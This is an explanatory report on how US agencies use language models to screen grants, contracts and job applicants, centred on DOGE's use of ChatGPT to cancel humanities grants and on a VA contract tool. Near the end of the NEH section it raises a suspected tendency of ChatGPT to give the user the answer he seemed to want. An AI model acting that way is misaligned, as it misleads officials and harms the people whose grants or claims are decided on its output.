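# Language models in government administration: political bias and error in decisions about people, grants and texts

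## What does it mean for an agency to decide with a language model?

Public agencies have begun to use large language models in work that leads to decisions about people and organisations, such as who receives a benefit, which grants continue, which job applications a manager reads and which immigration files an officer opens first. A large language model (LLM, or "the model") is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to a written instruction, called the prompt. ChatGPT and Gemini are familiar examples. Much of the work is clerical and attracts little notice. The disputes mostly concern screening, which means sorting many cases to pick out those that officials will act on or examine more closely. Critics complain that the models get cases wrong and that the results favour a political side. Judging either complaint requires knowing what the model does with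 a file and at what point in the decision.

### How a model sorts a text

To classify grants with an LLM, an official writes a prompt that contains a question, usually the permitted answers, and the text of the grant. The question might be whether the project concerns climate policy, yes or no. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" has 0.15, the model will normally output "yes", which becomes the classification. Many recent models generate working text before the answer, which tends to help on hard questions, but they still generate the answer token by token.

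The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal weights until it predicts text well, and then adjust them further so that its answers score highly with human raters or automatic checks. Nobody defines "climate policy" at any stage, so unless the prompt supplies a definition, the label depends on how that phrase and related phrases occur in the training text. Small changes in the wording of the prompt can change the label in a borderline case. The same file can also get a different label on a second run if the software picks at random among the likelier tokens. If the official also asks for a reason, the model generates one in the same way. The reason is not a record of the decision and may not correspond to what produced the label.

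Older methods work differently from LLMs. A keyword search for "climate" returns every text containing the word, including a study of the "climate of trust" in schools, and misses one that mentions only global warming. An LLM will usually get both right. A fixed rule attaches a result to a condition that a person wrote in advance. To build a statistical risk score, analysts choose variables, such as length of employment or number of earlier claims, and fit weights to past cases whose outcomes they know. The agency then picks the score above which it will act. Such a score can be inaccurate or unfair, but the list of variables is finite, and analysts can use the past cases to measure how often the score errs.

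An LLM needs neither the list nor the past cases. An official can invent a category in the morning and have ten thousand files sorted by it that afternoon, but nobody will know the error rate unless someone checks a sample by hand. The result is also harder to audit. Administrators can trace a surprising database query step by step, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's flag may be hard to explain or reproduce.

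Automated systems made errors before LLMs, even when their logic could be traced. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, report that a system Michigan deployed in 2013 to identify fraudulent unemployment claims led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. The software used logic trees, a form of fixed rule. For example, a claimant who failed to return a questionnaire received a fraud finding, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023).

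### Wrong flags and missed cases

A false positive is a case wrongly flagged, such as an honest claimant marked as a fraud. A false negative is a case that should have been flagged but was not. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were correctly flagged.

Michigan's own reviews show how low precision can fall. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had by then re-examined 22,427 of the automated fraud findings and upheld 1,462, a precision of about 6.5%. The completed review reversed a smaller share. According to SBAM, the Small Business Association of Michigan, the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and an investigator had then taken over. The investigators may not account for this difference, because the cases that reached them may have been stronger from the start, and a 44%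 reversal rate is poor in any case. These figures also don't measure how many real frauds the software missed, since the reviewers looked only at cases it had flagged. The State of Michigan (2022) later settled a class action over the accusations for $20 million.

A model's precision depends heavily on how rare its target is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the 9,900 honest ones. Of its 585 flags, 495 are wrong. The model is right on about 95% of all claims, a figure a vendor could truthfully advertise, but its precision is about 15%.

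All three terms presuppose a right answer. Investigators can often establish whether a claimant lied about her wages, but it is harder to establish whether a grant "promotes DEI" without a definition to check against. (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, a label for policies that the US administration in January 2025 ordered agencies to end.) Reviewers can count how often they disagree with the model, but it is unclear which disagreements are errors.

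### Where in a decision the model enters

Even a routine benefit decision has several steps. Magesh and colleagues describe them for unemployment insurance in Colorado, where they built and tested an LLM tool with the state's labor department. A worker files a claim explaining how the job ended. The employer gets notice and may dispute the account. An adjudicator, the official who decides the claim, checks whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and lost the job through no fault of their own. If the accounts conflict, the adjudicator sends questions to one or both sides. Either side can appeal the outcome to an administrative law judge.

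The Colorado tool helps adjudicators write follow-up questions. One model lists topics to follow up, such as an accusation of falling asleep on the night shift. The adjudicator chooses from the list, another model drafts questions on those topics, and the adjudicator edits or deletes them before any are sent. In a randomised trial on historical cases, adjudicators rated the tool highly, but Magesh and colleagues found no gain in quality or speed over a control group without it.

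An agency could use a language model to extract facts from a file, summarise it, flag it, write the reasons for a decision, recommend an outcome, or decide outright. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists summarising documents and preparing first drafts among the common federal uses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US immigration police, uses an AI system from the data company Palantir to summarise and categorise calls to a tip line. Another system, called ELITE, generates leads, which officers are to review by hand.

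The same mistake causes very different harm at each of these points. In an invented case, a hotel cook quits to look after her sick father, which can count as leaving through no fault of her own. Her two-page statement is mostly about her shifts and mentions her father in one sentence near the end. The model's output doesn't account for that sentence and treats her as having quit over her schedule.

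If the model is only drafting questions, the adjudicator gets a pointless question about shifts and spends a minute deleting it. If it is extracting facts, the "reason for leaving" field is now wrong. An adjudicator with the statement open will probably correct it, but if the field feeds a later rule or score, the error is passed on without the sentence that would expose it. A summary is riskier than it sounds, because an experienced reader may notice a false statement in it but can't tell from the summary alone that something was left out, and an adjudicator with sixty files to finish may never open the two-page statement.

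The effect of a flag depends on what the agency uses it for. If the model flags the cook's claim as suspicious, she waits while someone checks it, and the check may well clear her. If the agency uses flags to pick out claims for quick payment and the model doesn't flag hers, it stays in the pile and no one has any reason to ask why. When the model only writes the reasons, the adjudicator may have read everything and refused the claim on a sound ground, such as insufficient earnings, but the letter tells her it was because she quit over her shifts, so she appeals against the wrong reason. When the model recommends denial, the adjudicator sees the recommendation before the evidence, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, which is called automation bias. If the model itself decides and denies the claim, she gets no money until an appeal succeeds.

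The most important question is whether a person still reads the cook's own words before the consequence reaches her. The tool's formal label doesn't reliably show whether this happens. US executive policy reserves its strictest category, "high-impact" AI, for systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people, and a summary may not look like a basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, objected to this test in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. She thought it much easier to establish whether a system is part of the decision-making process, and the cook's case suggests she is right.

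### Three sources of political skew

If an agency's screening flags mostly projects favored by one party, an official may have asked for that result. A test that an official writes into the prompt is an instructed criterion, and it can be openly political. FedScoop reported that the Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, has two tools that identify grants and job descriptions in conflict with the president's orders against DEI. If those tools flag mainly progressive projects, they are working as intended. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, argue that the concern in this case is more about the policy than about the idea that agencies should comply with executive orders. That seems broadly correct, and a more accurate model would not resolve the concern, because it would carry out the policy more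 thoroughly. The choice of tool still matters when the criterion is vague, because the model's training then fills in what the official left out.

A skew can also come from the model itself. Model lean is a political tendency in the outputs that nobody asked for in the prompt. For example, a model told to grade only how well a job application is written might give an otherwise identical application a lower mark when the applicant mentions volunteering for one party instead of the other. Reading the prompt would not reveal this lean, but researchers can test for it by swapping the party and keeping everything else the same.

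An agency can also introduce political bias through its choice of which cases to screen. Suppose two administrations each awarded 500 sound grants, and a model wrongly flags 5% of the grants from each. If the agency screens all 1,000, it will get about 50 wrong flags, split about evenly between the administrations. If it screens only the earlier administration's grants, it will get about 25, all of them on that administration's awards. An outsider would need the list of screened grants to detect this bias, because the prompt and the model would not reveal it.

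These sources can combine, and the output alone seldom shows which ones are present. They also need different remedies. A court can ask whether an official's criterion is lawful, but changing the criterion won't correct the model's political lean. If the selection of files is one-sided, it will remain so even if the agency switches to a better-balanced model.

### How widely US agencies use models

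Federal law requires most US agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, published the latest consolidated edition in April 2026. It covers 2025 and lists 3,611 use cases. Brookings counts 41 reporting agencies and a 69% rise in use cases over 2024, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%. The percentages differ because Government Executive starts from 1,757 use cases in 2024, whereas Brookings' percentage implies a 2024 total of about 2,100.

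Neither percentage is a good measure of growth in use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 because of a change in reporting, its spokeswoman told FedScoop. Many entries are also for planned systems. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent recount of OMB's file, finds 1,040 systems deployed, 440 in pilot, 1,479 not yet deployed and 314 retired, with no stage given for the rest.

Only some of these systems are LLMs, since the inventory also includes facial recognition, scientific software and much else. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted generative AI separately, including LLMs and image and audio generators. At 11 agencies, GAO found 32 such uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024. General-purpose chatbots have since spread widely. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies reported giving at least one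 major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Each of those employees can paste a file into a prompt, so the number of use cases is a poor measure of how many decisions involve a model.

The entries give little detail. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field an agency may have to fill in, including the system's purpose, outputs, vendor and underlying data, but has no field for the prompt, the error rate or the number of cases processed. One field covers demographic variables that the system uses explicitly, which suits a statistical risk score, but none covers political criteria. For high-impact systems, agencies report whether testing took place, but not the results. Brookings found that, even with these limited requirements, more than 85% of the deployed high-impact systems lacked some of the required information on risk. Sanders and Schneier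 note that descriptions are typically a single sentence. FedScoop reported that the Justice Department's entry for one high-impact generative AI tool gives its use as "integration and analysis of case information".

Unless a use is high-impact, OMB lets agencies group summaries of long reports, first drafts and the sorting of incoming email in the inventory instead of listing each use separately. The cook's claim went wrong partly at these steps. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The inventory also leaves out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit created in January 2025, whose staff used ChatGPT in cancelling humanities grants.

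Other gaps come from delay or from an agency's own judgment. In August 2026 the FBI's chief AI officer said the bureau had 139 approved uses, but its published list showed only 50, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). At the Small Business Administration, the inspector general found that a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans was missing from the inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that he considered the pilot high-impact, but managers replied that it did not qualify, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent.

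An outsider also cannot count on recovering the prompt later. Under the National Archives guidance, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. The material can become a record if an agency relies on it in a decision, but some of these records count as "transitory", and staff may destroy them once they no longer need them.

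## How was ChatGPT used to cancel humanities grants?

In early April 2025, DOGE staff cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded. The NEH is a federal agency that pays for historical research, scholarly editions, archives, museum exhibits and documentaries, and it had hardly ever taken back a grant. Grantees and scholarly associations sued and obtained emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony about how DOGE had chosen the grants. In May 2026, Judge McMahon, who heard the case in federal court in New York, reconstructed the process and held the cancellations unlawful and unconstitutional (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*). One of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), has published the main exhibits.

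### The executive orders and the staff ratings

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI and "environmental justice" programs and grants as far as the law allowed, and to identify grantees that had received money to "provide or advance" such work since President Biden took office on January 20, 2021. In a separate order that day, he told agencies to stop funding "gender ideology". An order of February 26 gave agency heads 30 days to review their existing grants in consultation with DOGE and, where the law permitted, to cancel or modify them.

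Before anyone from DOGE arrived, NEH staff began rating each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or N/A (not applicable), depending on how closely it seemed to involve the subjects of the orders. Michael McDonald, who was acting chair when the cancellations went out, testified that the purpose was to identify grants for possible termination. Staff left out grants from before Biden's term, which limited the pool of grants that might be cancelled.

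### DOGE's keyword lists

Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders on March 12, 2025. Neither had worked in government before joining the administration, and neither had ever reviewed a humanities project. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for terms he called "Detection Codes", including "Tribal", "Immigrants", "Equality", "Melting Pot" and "Gay". *When DOGE unleashed ChatGPT on the humanities* (Schuessler, 2026) reports that there were about three dozen of these terms. Fox sorted the matching grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he conceded under oath were subjective. One of the "craziest" was for a virtual-reality tour of Mesa Verde National Park and another site, with commentary from Native American communities.

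Neither this older kind of screening nor the list that Cavanaugh sent McDonald on the day of the meeting needed a language model. The list, titled "Biden Grants", contained 1,295 awards with about $322 million still unpaid, which Cavanaugh thought the government could "presumably" claw back. McDonald later testified that he understood the aim was to "start afresh", with as clean a slate as possible.

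The next day Adam Wolfson, NEH's assistant chair for programs, sent the two men the staff ratings. Schuessler writes that the DOGE team made its own evaluations with ChatGPT instead of drawing on the staff's. But McMahon found that Fox and Cavanaugh started from the staff spreadsheet and added to it, and Cavanaugh testified that the final list combined the two. This disagreement affects how much of the outcome can be attributed to ChatGPT.

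### The prompt and what it left out

Fox used ChatGPT on the grants that staff had rated N/A. He testified that he wanted to find more grants to put "on the road to termination". For each one, he submitted the short description from NEH's spreadsheet with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the model to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters", beginning with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. The only other instruction, which appears in the wording that ACLS gives, was to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

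Fox admitted that the prompt did not define DEI and that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The meaning therefore depended on the model's training, and people use the term for things as different as hiring quotas and wheelchair ramps. By his own account, Fox also did nothing to keep the model from sorting grants by race.

ChatGPT was also not given the grant applications. It had only the spreadsheet description of each project, usually a paragraph in which the applicant was trying to make the project sound worthwhile to an earlier administration. An NEH proposal normally goes through a panel of expert reviewers, the agency's staff, an advisory council and the chair, and this process produces a substantial file. When a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether he and Fox had looked at the applications or other outside sources, he answered, "We did not." He considered the spreadsheet description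 thorough.

The most consequential gap was probably that Fox didn't ask about a grant's purpose. Trump's order concerned money given to "provide or advance" DEI programs, services or activities. Fox asked whether a description related "at all" to DEI, which is a much broader test. A history of a racial massacre relates to race on almost any reading, but its author may not run a diversity program or have a view on whether anyone should. A book attacking DEI would also relate to it. Even if the model had answered Fox's question correctly for every grant, it could still have flagged many that the order didn't cover.

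The required format made matters worse because it allowed only yes or no, with no way to mark a case as unclear. It also put the explanation after the answer, so the explanation was likely to support whatever label the model had already given.

### What ChatGPT returned

One grant supported a history called *How the City Became Plastic*. According to the grant description, plastics companies persuaded city officials to rewrite building codes and waste rules between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes." Its explanation restated that the industry had influenced municipal officials, with effects on waste management and infrastructure codes, and ended with the tag "#DEI". It did not connect plastics to diversity, equity or inclusion. At more than 170 characters, the answer also exceeded the prompt's length limit. It contained the words "This description", which the prompt banned, though Fox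 may have added that ban after this run.

Another project would have recovered ancient writings attributed to Moses that lie outside the Hebrew Bible, such as the *Testament of Moses*, by photographing damaged manuscripts at many wavelengths to make lost text legible. The explanation for the flag was a single sentence about the project's "important insight into Jewish thought". The apparent link is that the texts concern a minority religion, which has nothing to do with what the researchers proposed to do.

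ChatGPT also flagged a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The project documented surveillance, detention camps and restrictions on language and worship. McMahon infers that ChatGPT flagged the study because it concerned the threatened erasure of an ethnic and religious group. She notes that the first Trump administration had condemned the persecution.

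The fourth example is a plan by a medical history library at the University of Minnesota to digitise flap books, which have paper parts that readers lift to see what lies beneath. The library wanted online readers to be able to lift the flaps too. According to ChatGPT's explanation, the project addressed a gap in digitisation practice and so was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". The word "inclusivity" usually refers to people, but here it refers to objects, as if a gap in what libraries digitise were a group that someone had left out.

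The ruling records McDonald's opinion on only one of these four, the flap books. Under oath he agreed that the rationale identified no DEI component, and he said that it "mischaracterizes the grant". When lawyers showed him other grants, he saw no DEI in a plan to align humanities courses with careers at small and mid-sized colleges, whose description mentioned "underserved students". He said the same about digitising African-American newspapers from Los Angeles and the Bay Area, and about a documentary on the Colfax massacre of 1873, in which a white mob murdered dozens of Black men in Louisiana. His answers carry some weight because he was unsympathetic to DEI. Schuessler reports that he had been chief legal strategist at a conservative group known for opposing affirmative action, and that he complained in the same deposition about the uniformity of progressive ideology in the humanities.

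Fox disagreed with McDonald about the Colfax documentary, testifying that ChatGPT had classified it correctly because it was "focused on a singular race". He also endorsed the flag on a film about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust, because the film dealt with Jewish culture and women's voices. Both flags were correct by Fox's standard but false positives by McDonald's. Nobody had written down a standard that could settle the disagreement, so there is no single error rate for the exercise.

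Some of ChatGPT's outputs are hard to defend by any standard. It flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, the digitisation of Boston Pops concert tapes and an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome. It was also inconsistent. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, found that eleven grants in the spreadsheet were for new heating and air-conditioning equipment. ChatGPT flagged two of them. It flagged one, for a history museum in High Point, North Carolina, with the explanation that better preservation would give "greater access to diverse audiences". It flagged the other, for a museum in Vermont, for environmental sustainability, although the prompt did not ask about the environment.

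### From the spreadsheet to the termination notices

Fox then merged the results into a single list. According to ACLS, he marked a grant as DEI if staff had flagged it as at risk of promoting DEI or gender ideology, so a "low" rating seems to have counted as much as a "high" one. For grants staff rated N/A, he used ChatGPT's answer and copied its explanation word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale". Both kinds of entry appear in *Grants Implicated by Equal Protection Claim* (2026), a court exhibit drawn from DOGE's spreadsheet. The entry for a summer institute on data methods in the study of slavery reads "NEH identified DEI involvement." The entry for the Colfax documentary is a full sentence about an event that affected Black civil rights.

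McDonald received the list without being told where the rationales came from, and testified that he did not know Fox had used ChatGPT. He also testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. He still noticed that many of the rationales failed to justify termination. In an email to Fox on April 1, he wrote that projects should continue wherever the rationale "makes clear that there is no DEI component", and called many of the grants "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". But he acknowledged that DOGE wanted to cut spending to reduce the deficit, and told Fox "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation to continue those projects.

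By then Fox and Cavanaugh had been pressing McDonald for some time. On March 31 Fox told him that DOGE was getting "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. On the eve of the main round of notices, the two men added more grants that staff had rated N/A. DOGE's additions included a Holocaust education program at a Catholic university, which McDonald considered neither DEI nor a waste of money.

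Fox sent the notices between April 1 and April 3 from an address outside NEH's email system. They were signed with McDonald's name, but McDonald testified that he had not typed the signature. On April 3 Fox reported that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organisations had arrived. One version of the letter says that the grant no longer serves the agency's needs and priorities and that NEH is moving its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It does not mention DEI, the particular project or ChatGPT.

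A grantee could not have learned from such a letter that a model had played any part. The court could not learn it at first either, because the government produced 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none of them described keyword searches or AI. After McMahon ordered the government to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more. The prompt came to light through those documents and the depositions.

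### How many grants did ChatGPT flag?

Rogelberg reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 grants, or 91%. The total should be 1,162, because the descriptions occupy rows 2 to 1,163 of the spreadsheet. ACLS also gives 1,162. Rogelberg's total probably includes the row of column headings.

It is more doubtful that ChatGPT flagged all 1,057 grants. Schuessler describes 1,057 as the number flagged in the DOGE team's initial spreadsheet, without saying that ChatGPT flagged them all. McMahon writes that DOGE identified 1,057 grants as related to DEI "in this manner", in a passage mostly about ChatGPT, but she cites the list of terminated grants and testimony by McDonald that she cites earlier in the ruling to support her account of the staff ratings. The figure is most likely the total from both the staff and ChatGPT, since Fox's merged list marked a grant as DEI if either had rated it that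 way.

That reading also fits her statement that Fox applied ChatGPT to the N/A grants. Seventy pages later, she writes that he entered "each grant's description". The context and the exhibit support reading this as each N/A grant, though the phrase could cover all the grants. The sentence appears in her account of the second stage of review, after the staff had handed over their ratings. And if Fox had run every grant through the model, there would have been little reason to fill the exhibit's rationale column for some of them with a stock phrase crediting NEH.

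By a rough estimate, ChatGPT answered "Yes" to between 60% and 80% of the grant descriptions it was given. About 1,477 grants ended up on DOGE's cancellation lists and about 40 Biden-era grants survived, so the pool was around 1,517. If 1,162 of these were the N/A grants that went to ChatGPT, staff had flagged the other 355 or so, and ChatGPT accounts for about 700 of the 1,057 DEI marks. If the pool at that stage was instead the 1,295 grants on Cavanaugh's list, the same subtraction leaves about 920. These figures depend on lists that may not match exactly. Counting the "Yes" entries in the spreadsheet would give the actual number, but neither the ruling nor ACLS's guide to the exhibits includes a count.

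Even the low end of that range is striking, because staff had already looked at these grants and found nothing in them that the orders applied to.

### How much difference did the model make?

In the government's account, people made the decisions and ChatGPT had a minor role. The government argued in its brief that Fox had used the tool only to "bring out the context" in which a grant might relate to DEI and to "inform DEI rationale". Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

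The evidence is against what this account says about human review. McMahon found that neither Fox nor the government could point to one case in which Fox had read a rationale, disagreed with it and spared the grant. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of those to keep. So a "Yes" was final in practice. The officials do seem to have used their own judgement after a "No", because they cancelled hundreds of grants that had no DEI mark.

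Those unmarked grants support the government on a different point, that the model did not determine the overall result. If 1,057 of about 1,517 grants had a DEI mark, about 460 did not, and DOGE cancelled all but 40 of these, or roughly nine in ten. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Schuessler reports that Fox and Cavanaugh described some of their later additions as DEI-related and others as merely "wasteful". Even so, a museum that wanted new air conditioning would probably have lost its grant whatever ChatGPT had answered. The grants that survived were mostly for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein.

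McMahon writes that DOGE terminated the 1,057 grants because of the DEI label "and that basis alone", but also that officials uniformly flagged grants for termination because they were Biden grants. DOGE could have given both reasons at different stages, but the two findings conflict on what would have happened to a particular grant under a better model. The survival rate of the unmarked grants suggests that the wish to clear out the previous administration's awards had more effect than the label did.

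ChatGPT made a difference by allowing two people with no background in the subject to attach a written reason to hundreds of grants within weeks, after the agency's own staff had found no such reason. DOGE later used the DEI label in public. In May 2025 it listed cancelled grants on the social network X and announced that future awards would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". When McDonald tried to save projects, he had to argue against rationales without knowing where they came from.

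### Which political skew does the evidence show?

The clearest source of skew is the criterion in ChatGPT's instructions. Trump's orders made DEI a ground for cancelling grants, and Fox wrote the term into the prompt. The government said in a filing that it did "not dispute" that it had terminated grants for their perceived relation to DEI.

The choice of grants to review was just as one-sided. The staff review began with January 2021, the DOGE list was titled "Biden Grants", and nothing in the ruling suggests that anyone put earlier awards to ChatGPT. People, not ChatGPT, drew up the list of grants to keep, and it was uneven too. McMahon notes that it included work on Victorian poets, a German theologian and an Italian composer, but no project about Indigenous Americans.

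This evidence can't establish whether ChatGPT added a political bias of its own. ChatGPT flagged a discussion series on Chinese American veterans but answered "No" for a reading program for veterans and others in West Texas because it "focuses on veterans", which might suggest bias. But the descriptions differed in other ways, so this comparison is no substitute for a controlled test that changes only the group named. Fox had also asked about diversity, which invited a different answer for a project about an ethnic minority. Many of the worst errors, such as those involving Roman law and recordings of Sousa marches, have no obvious political direction, since conservatives have as much reason as anyone to value these subjects. These errors look more like the result of a vague question, perhaps made worse by a tendency to give the user the answer he seemed to want. McMahon suspected this tendency,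 but nobody tested for it.

### The National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) also cancelled grants in the spring of 2025 with DOGE's involvement. In October 2026 the legal group Democracy Forward obtained messages to and from Zachary Terrell, a DOGE affiliate at the agency. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) reports that the messages suggest Terrell recommended ending grants from programs that Congress had required, and that he worked from a list from the Florida governor's office. On May 19, 2025, he wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants" to terminate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has testified that the White House was not involved in choosing which NSF proposals get funding. The White House denied any conflict with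 his testimony, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that Kratsios had been speaking for his own office.

In these exchanges, officials pass lists of grants to one another, and nothing shows that they used a language model. Passing lists is enough to produce a politically selective result without any AI. The exchanges do not show how the White House and the governor's office compiled their lists, and the government redacted the list that followed Terrell's message of May 19. At NEH, too, the first documents the government produced contained no trace of ChatGPT.

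## What errors have models made in sorting contracts, job applicants and asylum files?

ChatGPT's error rate on the humanities grants can't be calculated, because nobody had settled what counted as DEI. Agencies have also used models for questions with much clearer answers, such as what a contract is worth, whether a recruit has worked as a police officer, or what an asylum seeker said in an interview. Some of these projects were also politically motivated, but their main problem was wrong outputs.

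### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The February 2025 executive order that gave agencies 30 days to review their grants also covered contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, counted 76,000 contracts. DOGE assigned the review to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who had founded a small e-commerce company, with no experience in government or health care. He started on March 17 and finished the first version of a screening tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged, and asked half a dozen experts in AI and procurement to examine them.

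The tool ran each contract through an OpenAI model twice, first to extract basic facts, such as the contract number and total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Both passes began with the same general instructions, so the model received material about DEI and "soft services" even when it only had to extract basic facts. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions like these can confuse a model.

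On both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, because the code cut off the rest. Other OpenAI models accepted more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for. The first few pages of a VA contract contain little more than summary information, so the model often judged a service from text that barely described it.

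The plainest error came in the first pass, when the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the model had picked an irrelevant number off the page, and in others the file was an outdated version of the contract. Lavingia didn't need a language model for this step, because the right figures were available in public databases such as USASpending. The mistake was easy to spot, since the values added up to more than $37 billion and sorting the contracts by value would have shown the same figure about 1,100 times. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the amounts.

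The second pass required judgement, but the prompt gave little guidance. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, level 0 was direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, which the VA was to keep. Level 1 included consultants whose work VA staff could not take over. Services "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care were "munchable". Lavingia did not define "core medical/benefits" or explain what made a consultant necessary. He also asked the model to consider whether prices were reasonable without giving it normal prices for comparison.

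The model flagged several contracts for internet connections because they were remote from clinical work and VA staff could probably provide them. It flagged another contract as administrative support rather than direct patient care, even though it described the services as essential to accurate medical records and billing. These results are absurd for a hospital system, which depends on many services besides patient care, but they follow fairly closely from the prompt, which made direct patient care the test. A more capable model might have made allowances, though the fault was mostly in the test.

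The model clearly misclassified the contract for ceiling lifts, which staff use to reposition patients. The contract paid for preventive maintenance of the lifts at VA medical centres, including three sites in Maryland, and its text described the lifts as critical safety devices. The model extracted none of this and labelled every field "not found". It still classified the contract as munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services", so it treated missing information as a reason to cancel. A few lines of ordinary code could have set aside any file with empty fields for a person to read.

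DOGE's revisions to the prompt probably made such flags more common. The prompt included clarifications based on earlier mistakes, and ProPublica found that all of them dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought they came from a session in which a colleague had complained that the tool wasn't aggressive enough. Correcting only false negatives tends to make a model flag more, which usually lowers its precision. The prompt also listed work that VA staff could "easily" take over, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason. But the VA had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut around 80,000 jobs. Lavingia conceded that outside companies might do some of this work better.

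The prompt also told the model to flag contracts related to DEI, again without a definition, but the model flagged very few on that ground. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such information would rarely appear in a contract's opening pages. The NEH descriptions, by contrast, summarised each project's subject, which in the humanities is often religion, race or nationality. A political criterion in a prompt can therefore skew the resulting list only if the texts contain something the model can connect with it.

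### How many contracts did the VA cancel because of the tool?

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall. By June 2025, ProPublica had found that at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list had been cancelled. One of these paid for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, another for analysing blood samples in a research project, and a third for tools to measure and improve nursing care.

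Two dozen is a minimum, because the VA had not released a reliable list of cancelled contracts to compare with the tool's. In May 2025 it gave Congress a list that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King called "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", according to ProPublica. They asked the department's inspector general to investigate. Even a complete list would leave the cause of the cancellations uncertain, because DOGE had been choosing VA contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived, and officials could have picked a flagged contract for other reasons. The tool could have led to anywhere from a handful of cancellations to several hundred.

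Lavingia told ProPublica that "mistakes were made" and that he would never recommend running his code and acting on its output. He said he had given VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that nobody terminated a contract "without human review". The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said decisions followed multiple reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. He called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said the VA would not cancel services to veterans without a contingency plan.

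The VA may well have reviewed every contract, but some of its earlier reviews were superficial. Before Lavingia's tool existed, DOGE sometimes gave staff only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Many people at the VA could not tell who made the final decisions. It is unclear whether staff had more time or space to justify contracts when they received the tool's list.

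### Recruits at Immigration and Customs Enforcement

NBC News, citing two unnamed officials, reported that an AI tool for scanning résumés had put inexperienced Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) recruits on a training course meant for people with law enforcement experience. *ICE Barbie's Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*, a Daily Beast article summarising the NBC report, says the tool accepted people who had worked as a "compliance officer" or who wrote that they hoped to become an officer. The course was four weeks of online training. Recruits without experience were supposed to spend eight weeks at an academy in Georgia, where they would study immigration law, learn to handle firearms and pass fitness tests. ICE had orders to hire 10,000 officers by the end of 2025.

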